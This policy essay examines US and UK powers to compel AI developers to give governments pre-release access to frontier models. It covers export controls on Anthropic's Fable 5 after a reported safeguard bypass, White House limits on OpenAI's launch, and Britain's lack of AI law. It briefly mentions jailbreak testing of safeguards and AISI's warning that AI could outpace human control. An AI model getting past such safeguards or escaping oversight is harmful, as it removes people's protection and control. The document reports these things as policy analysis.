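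A company can also sue after officials retaliate. In the California case, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. The Pentagon argued that the dispute was only about a contract. Lin rejected this, citing *Vullo* for the point that officials can attack speech through a company's business relationships.

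Refusing a demand is not necessarily speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something does not automatically violate the First Amendment, although Trump's and Hegseth's insults were evidence that they also objected to what Anthropic said. A company that quietly refuses to hand over its code may have a weaker First Amendment claim than one that explains its refusal publicly. Officials are safer if their reasons for punishing a company don't include its opinions.

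Officials also need a statute that authorises the particular penalty. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But he did not withdraw the order, and law firms warned clients to reconsider their relationships with the company. Lin blocked the order 27 days after Hegseth announced it. An unlawful threat can do a lot of damage in a month, especially to a company with less money for lawyers than Anthropic. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that Trump's executive order on frontier models raises a related problem, because it relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

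### Which powers can produce a test or code

| Means | Could it produce a test or code? |
|---|---|
| Private request | Yes, if the company agrees |
| Publicity or a summons | Sometimes, if the request is specific and cheap to meet |
| Contract conditions | Yes, for models the government buys |
| Consumer and privacy law | Records and existing test results, within the regulator's remit |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | No |
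| Defense Production Act | Probably records, possibly code, but new tests are doubtful |

A designation can only make refusal expensive; it doesn't give officials the right to enter a laboratory or examine a model. A company that has lost its government business also has less reason to keep cooperating with testers. A designation may frighten other companies into agreeing, but the government faces lawsuits and loses a supplier. It is also too severe to be a credible response to a minor refusal.

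Contract conditions are the most reliable way to get a model tested, because the company agrees to them in advance and the agency can withhold payment. They would not have helped AISI get access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, since Google did not need a British government contract to launch it. If a company doesn't want the government's business, the information powers in the Defense Production Act are the closest thing American officials have to a right of access. Officials would have to be ready to defend their use of those powers in court, and the company could release its model while the case went on.

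## What did US export controls on Anthropic achieve in June 2026?

Anthropic lost government business when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, but it did not change its terms. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to pressure Anthropic and got results much faster. Within hours of receiving a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer worldwide. It restored general access 19 days later, after tightening its safeguards and promising to cooperate more with the government.

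### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer networks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public version.

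Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Officials had also told Anthropic that the launch would be the first test case for the executive order, according to unnamed sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

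After the launch, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. On Friday 12 June officials called Anthropic, and at 5:21 p.m. the company received Lutnick's letter.

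Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, a notice telling one company that a named item needs an export licence. Anthropic had to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or any "foreign person", wherever that person was. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement took effect immediately and had no end date. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not give Anthropic the evidence for this.

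The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking their location would not have been enough, because a "foreign person" includes anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, even if they live in the United States. A student in Boston on a visa counted, as did some of Anthropic's own engineers. Serving only American companies would not have worked either, because they employ foreigners too. Reddie suggests that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but Anthropic had few lawful alternatives that evening.

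### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Many of them probably wanted the models to find flaws in their own software.

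On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations he had listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce".

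### Two accounts of the same Friday

A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the export controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the fullest version of the government's case, which came from David Sacks, an adviser to Trump. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company had refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. He called the controls a reluctant last resort. InfoQ (2026) quotes him as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable 5 would then return to general release.

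Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding" and said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei was available. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, but the source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

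Both accounts could be partly true. A company that asks for evidence before recalling a product from hundreds of millions of people may seem uncooperative to officials who think an attack is imminent. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked when officials had first raised their concern, whether officials had sought a voluntary fix, and how long they had waited before issuing the order.

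Anthropic has published more evidence than the government about how dangerous the bypass was. Officials told Fox Business that it had opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic tested the technique and reported that many less capable models could find the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw in only one case, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it did name the models it tested.

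Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that does such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought better of the safeguards than the order implied, although they may have formed that opinion after 12 June.

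Some commentators suspected retaliation. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon, and Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similarly capable models from other companies. But Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days. That fits Sacks's description of the controls as temporary better than it fits a campaign to ruin the company.

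The controls led Anthropic to train a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which makes the product less useful to customers. If other models already offered attackers the same help, the gain in security was small. In the meantime, security teams lost a tool for finding and repairing flaws, and Axios reported that this loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies.

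### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He did not elaborate. When he lifted the controls four days later, Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

- For models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, it will give chosen government bodies expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. They can run their own tests before broad release, and Anthropic will assign technical staff to help them.
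- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tell officials about them, and share its new safeguards for independent testing. Officials will also see its reports on attackers before publication, and it will join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the executive order created.
- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities, and provide computing power and expertise for government testing.
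- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic's commitment on early access covers safeguards as well as models, which is useful because the June dispute was about safeguards. But the company did not say how many days of access it would give or who decides which models qualify. It also did not promise to delay a release if testers found a problem, or to hand over weights, source code or training records. Officials kept Anthropic's newest products off the market for more than two weeks but did not obtain a published right to inspect their internal workings.

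It is also hard to tell how much of this was new. Anthropic described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it had worked with the government on pre-deployment testing for nearly two years. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. Anthropic would therefore probably have agreed to much of the list without an export order.

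The four promises are voluntary in form, since no statute requires them, but the government arguably obtained them by compulsion. Anthropic made them weeks after it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, while it was losing sales of its best model and only Lutnick could decide when that would end. The threat of a law would probably have put less pressure on the company, because a law may take years or never pass, and these losses had already begun.

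There is less public evidence of an explicit deal to lift the controls in exchange for commitments. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, and wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Most likely, Anthropic was already inclined to make promises, and the order led it to make them sooner and to promise more.

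The order also raised the risk to Anthropic of breaking its voluntary agreements. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement but kept the power to send another letter. Officials can't sue Anthropic for giving testers a model late, but the company now knows they could respond by taking its next model off the market.

### Did the law allow it?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS applies the act through detailed regulations, and can use an is-informed letter to act against one company at once, without first publishing a draft rule for comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip exports to particular customers in China. The department usually keeps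 the letters private, and they often precede a public rule.

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

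**Is a model "technology"?** The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Weights fit this fairly well, because anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Mayer Brown writes that the department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also points out that Lutnick did not say which item Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was supposedly necessary for.

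**Is using a model remotely an export?** When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the model's weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. Legislators would have had little reason to vote for it if they thought BIS already had that power.

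To apply the controls to foreigners inside the United States, the government needed the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary users receive no such release, because they never see the model's weights, source code or design. BIS itself explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.

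The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, an ordinary chat with Fable 5 shouldn't count as a release just because someone could distill the model. This is a good argument from the wording of the rules, but distillation is still a security problem.

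Rozenshtein also suggests that if a model wrote working attack software for a foreign user, that answer might itself be controlled technology, which the user would plainly have received. But Lutnick restricted the models, not particular kinds of answer, so to rely on this argument the government would have to show that the safeguards were so weak that only a complete ban would work.

| What the government controls | Foreigners affected | Strength of the legal case |
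|---|---|---|
| Weights | Staff who can reach them | Strongest |
| Dangerous answers | Users who receive them | Arguable |
| Any use of the model | All users | Weakest |

Foreign researchers at Anthropic also lost access, and Rozenshtein observes that the government may have needed some of them to fix the weakness.

The letter's geographical reach is harder to defend. Section 744.22 covers military intelligence in listed countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreigner, including those from allied countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave him factual grounds to worry about foreign spies, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that basis. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government's legal framework was "facially plausible" and stronger than its case for the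 supply-chain designation. The Harvard essay, which analyses the letter's text, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay's assessment is more persuasive, because Lutnick made the broadest of the claims Rozenshtein had considered.

### No interagency review

The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences. Kessler told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and that none was necessary. He said that BIS has one procedure for deciding whether to grant a licence and another for telling a company that it needs one, and that the、second does not require formal approval from the other departments.

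That may be enough for section 744.22(b), which lets BIS notify a company directly. It is less convincing for section 4817, the other power Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(2) requires an interagency and public-notice process before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. The four House members had asked whether the department followed that process, and explaining how is-informed letters work does not answer their question.

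Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order. It could apply for a licence, but that meant asking for permission under a rule it disputed, and the House members were still trying to find out what criteria the department would use. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export-control decisions, with narrow exceptions, from the general laws on rulemaking and judicial review, so Anthropic couldn't bring the usual lawsuit asking a judge to strike down a federal agency's order as arbitrary or badly reasoned.

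Anthropic could still have argued that Lutnick exceeded his powers under the act or violated the Constitution, which is generally harder to prove. The government might then have relied on secret evidence, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Judicial review of agency action* (2020) allows it to give classified information to the court without showing it to the other side. Anthropic instead complied and negotiated, though it said publicly that it disagreed with the order.

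Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Anthropic's Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that the government had gone beyond the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge decided whether the order was lawful, so the government can make the same claim again.

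### OpenAI's restricted launch

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI's staff learned that the company would limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to release it only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies got the preview on 26 June. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

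OpenAI did not accept that GPT-5.6 was too dangerous to release. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, it said that the model fell short of the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework, and that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default". It said it was going along with the request because it saw this as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. The administration approved a general launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, according to a news report that the Center for American Progress quotes.

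The government therefore got more from OpenAI with a request than it had got from Anthropic before the letter. OpenAI never said it feared an export order, and it may have complied to keep good relations. But it had just watched a competitor lose its newest products overnight, and a preview for 20 companies was far better than no release.

### Is this a licensing system?

Officials soon gained influence over the companies' lists of early customers too. Anthropic and OpenAI had each given selected organisations early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays a CNBC report from 17 July that the government now had to approve both lists. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House said participation was voluntary. The government's index of withheld emails about cleared partners later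 supported the first part of this account.

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because the administration now decides what standards a new model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly against Anthropic. It objects mainly to the secrecy, because outsiders could not tell, for instance, if officials cleared one political party to use a powerful model before an election and turned down the other.

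The programme is hard to call voluntary because Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, has described those controls as the alternative to taking part. In the White House's defence, the executive order rules out mandatory licensing, and OpenAI agreed to a request. But when a congressman asked in July whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied, according to S&P Global, that developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose maker bypasses the order's process.

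Calling it a licensing system is still slightly misleading, because a licensing law would normally specify which models need approval, which tests they must pass, how long a decision can take and how to appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the new arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. In October, two months after officials had finished their framework, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

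A developer could ignore the process, release its model and challenge any export order in court. It might well win, given the doubts about whether using a hosted model is an export. But it could lose months of sales waiting for a ruling, while rivals that had cooperated sold their models.

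## Why does Britain still depend on goodwill for access to models?

British officials have no equivalent of the export order that took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. Sunak's government set up AISI inside a government department, without an act of Parliament. AISI can't delay a release or fine a company for refusing a test, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it would need legislation to compel access. Governments of both main parties have said since 2024 that they might legislate. Labour won an election after promising to, but Britain still had no bill in early December 2026.

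### The promised law

Sunak's Conservative government set out its conditions for legislating in February 2024, in its response to a public consultation on AI regulation. It would consider binding rules for developers of the most capable models if:

- existing safeguards no longer dealt adequately with the risks, and officials had found targeted measures that would
- it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively
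- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- the new rules would not unduly hold back innovation and competition

The government did not say how many broken commitments would be too many, or when it would next check, so a company could not tell from the list whether refusing a test would make legislation more likely. In May, after hearing that AISI was not getting all the access companies had agreed to, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged whoever won the coming election to be ready to legislate (Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*).

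Labour was more definite. Peter Kyle, then its technology spokesman, said in February 2024 that a Labour government would replace the voluntary testing agreement with a statutory code and make companies disclose their test results. The party's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), found a similar commitment in the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, but the speech did not name a bill.

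In November 2024 Kyle, by then technology secretary, said he would legislate the following year to make the testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. The government planned a short bill that would have required companies to submit their largest models to AISI. Ministers postponed it in early 2025, reportedly to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. They then considered a broader bill that would also cover copyright and so would have had more opponents. Keir Starmer's government introduced neither bill.

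Companies could reasonably conclude from these delays that a law was becoming less likely, and that Washington's views could hold up a British bill.

Parliament did give ministers one new power in section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly about harms from illegal AI-generated content. Rough reports that ministers had not used it by October 2026. The power would probably be a weak basis for demanding a hacking test before release, because such a test measures what a model can do and has little to do with illegal content.

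For much of this time, ministers could say that the voluntary system was working. In May 2026, one told MPs that AISI was among the only labs in the world to have engaged with every frontier company before deployment, including over Anthropic's Mythos, according to a record published by Westminster Brief. But eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that, after the American export controls in June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies. The committee published its warning on 7 July, and AISI lost access to a model two months later.

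### The White House request

Anthropic's decision not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI became public on 9 September 2026. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had "declined" to submit the model.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access, which was Ruberry's main point. It is less clear whether Anthropic made the decision freely. In its announcement, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to reach more partners in the US and abroad.

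On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

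A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said that the developers were American companies and that this had been White House policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy probably explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 two weeks earlier. Politico treated that decision as a sign that Anthropic had agreed to the request. But AISI had received the original Mythos in April and tested Fable 5 before its June launch. Either the policy was newer than the official implied, or American testers had finished with those models first.

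The request also seems to have covered three models launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had kept from AISI. There is less evidence about these three models than about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and no public source establishes what OpenAI did.

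AISI could still test Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models after their launch, but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not selling to the public or to anyone in Britain. Missing that model was probably the greater loss, since Anthropic restricts its Mythos models because of their hacking ability.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request, so developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, describes this as a softer stance on international safety work. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, and the administration made no public promise to leave AISI's access alone in future.

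The two newspaper reports were 17 days apart. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI by 9 September, so if the same policy was the reason, the interruption lasted at least 32 days.

Neither company had publicly fallen out with AISI. Britain's agreements were with the companies, but the companies needed the White House's goodwill more than Britain's. After the events of June, both had reason to fear that disappointing the White House would block their next release. Being easier to work with does little to protect AISI's access if a third party can interrupt it.

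The government's public position barely changed. On 23 September, the day before Politico's report, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling in early October to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

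The day after the Telegraph's report, the minister, Narayan (2026), promised in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to legislate "wherever necessary" but not to "look to law alone". He compared AISI's experts to the four factory inspectors Britain appointed in 1833, and said earlier factory laws had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. The comparison also supports a new law, because the 1833 act gave its inspectors a legal right to enter the mills. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts but no comparable right of access to models.

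### The committee's ten gaps

Two parliamentary committees called for legislation that autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes members of both houses, recommended a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

Byrne's committee began its own inquiry in October. It first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, including about how they work with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

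Its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, appeared on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's research but found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps and made recommendations for closing each. Three of them bear directly on what happens when a company refuses a request:

- **Access:** The government has no statutory power to obtain a model.
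- **Evidence before release:** Companies don't have to prove that a model is safe before they launch it.
- **Power to stop:** Officials can't restrict or halt a model's deployment.

Closing only the first gap would have limited value. AISI could insist on receiving a model three weeks before launch and find a serious fault, and the company could still release it. The committee made a similar point about the voluntary system, which it said does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". A duty to produce evidence would also shift some of the work to the company, which would have to make the case that its model was safe. At present, AISI has to find any fault using whatever access and time the company allows.

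The other gaps include the lack of compulsory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and controls on how companies use models internally before release. The last gap matters more as companies use unreleased models to build new ones, because a test just before launch would come too late to catch dangers from internal use.

The committee thinks no single law would be enough, and suggests Britain may need five kinds of measure together: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It wants ministers, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. AISI would inform those decisions but not have to make them.

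The report has political weight because seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party. But a select committee can't introduce government bills, and ministers can reject its advice. The committee also acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, which are outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach", develop most of the leading models.

### AISI's letter and Burnham's international plan

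AISI then gave ministers a stronger reason to act. On 29 November, its two directors sent a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day, Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. Byrne published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

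The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that evidence showed this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. They also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

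Burnham told the MPs that AI-assisted cyberattacks were also increasing, and that organisations had reported more of them to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He proposed four principles: human control of AI at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. For verification, he suggested outside experts might work inside the laboratories, which would give them a much closer view than AISI has had from connecting to models on company servers.

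Byrne asked whether the companies would accept this, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted an outside evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought intervention was needed. He did not say that any company had agreed to the principles.

Burnham chose to seek an international agreement before bringing in a British AI bill. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, calls on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Britain reserves the right to introduce protections at home before the talks end.

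An international agreement would address the complaint that Britain can't regulate an American industry alone. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that such an agreement needs the United States and China. Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements. The G20 also works by consensus and can't make law. Even if every member signed the compact, a company could still refuse to give AISI a model until a government wrote the commitment into national law.

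On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. She compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter reports that she also contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion the world spends on AI.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty the following day. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it regulated, and that no country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also said that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

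Britain already had a strong case for legislating under the conditions the Conservatives set in 2024. AISI had told the prime minister that existing safety methods had serious limits. The events of September had shown that voluntary access could fail for reasons outside AISI's control, and a Commons committee had found that the law did not fill the gap. Reynolds's objection is about the remaining condition, harm to innovation.

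### Would compulsion cost AISI its access?

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, opposes making AISI a regulator. The case for keeping it as a research body is that companies speak more freely to scientists than to officials who can punish them. A company that trusts AISI may send a model without safeguards, lend engineers to help test it, and admit that it doesn't understand a result. If AISI could fine the company, lawyers would review every answer, and the company might supply only what the law required. AISI could also find it harder to recruit researchers if they had to spend much of their time preparing court cases.

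British officials share some of this worry. Constantin cites a Guardian report that they fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. Early access is useful because it lets the government learn what models can do before attackers can buy them. AISI recently found, for example, that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

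The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI affects society, has argued that public authorities should have statutory powers to demand models and supporting documents, and to block a release that looks unsafe. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer quoted the institute's description of the government's approach as "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

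The worry about trust is a better argument against letting AISI punish companies than against giving it a legal right to see their models. Britain separates these jobs in aviation. Its air accident investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence, but their purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and a different body regulates airlines. Parliament could give AISI a similar right of access and let a separate regulator decide whether to fine a company or stop a release. Companies would still be somewhat cautious, knowing that AISI's findings might reach the regulator, but they already know that AISI works for the government and can publish what it finds.

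Relying on trust has also secured less access than its defenders suggest. Google gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. AISI had no power to punish anyone at the time. In September 2026, AISI's relations with Anthropic made no difference once the White House intervened.

Whether companies would launch elsewhere would depend on what the law required. Leading developers have already let AISI test models before release, so requiring them to continue would add little to their costs. They would have more reason to avoid Britain if they had to hand over copies of their model weights or if officials could delay a launch for months. Reynolds was responding to calls to slow AI as well as calls to test it, and his warning is more convincing as an argument against slowing it.

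Companies have sometimes held a product back from a market with stricter rules. Google opened its Bard chatbot to British and American users in March 2023 but didn't offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. Even a few months' delay would matter to British security teams that needed a new model to find flaws before attackers did.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could rely less on early access by setting standards for British firms that test AI and researching ways to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. They think its independence from both AI superpowers would help it be an honest broker. This work would make AISI more useful and perhaps harder for companies to ignore, but it wouldn't show ministers what an unreleased model can do.

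### Enforcing an order against an American company

Parliament can pass a law that applies to foreign companies doing business in Britain, as data protection and online safety laws already do. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country. It is harder to decide what to do when a company based in California ignores an order.

Britain has the most leverage over companies with staff, property and customers in the country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. A court could fine a local subsidiary or order it to produce documents it holds. Regulators could also ban a company from selling to British businesses until it complied, although this would hurt those businesses too, since British organisations get much of their advanced AI through American subscriptions and cloud services.

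A company without a British presence can refuse to comply. In October 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering requests for information under the Online Safety Act. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, said through its lawyers that it would not pay. American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more to lose in Britain than 4chan, but a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights online might have no assets in Britain for a court to seize.

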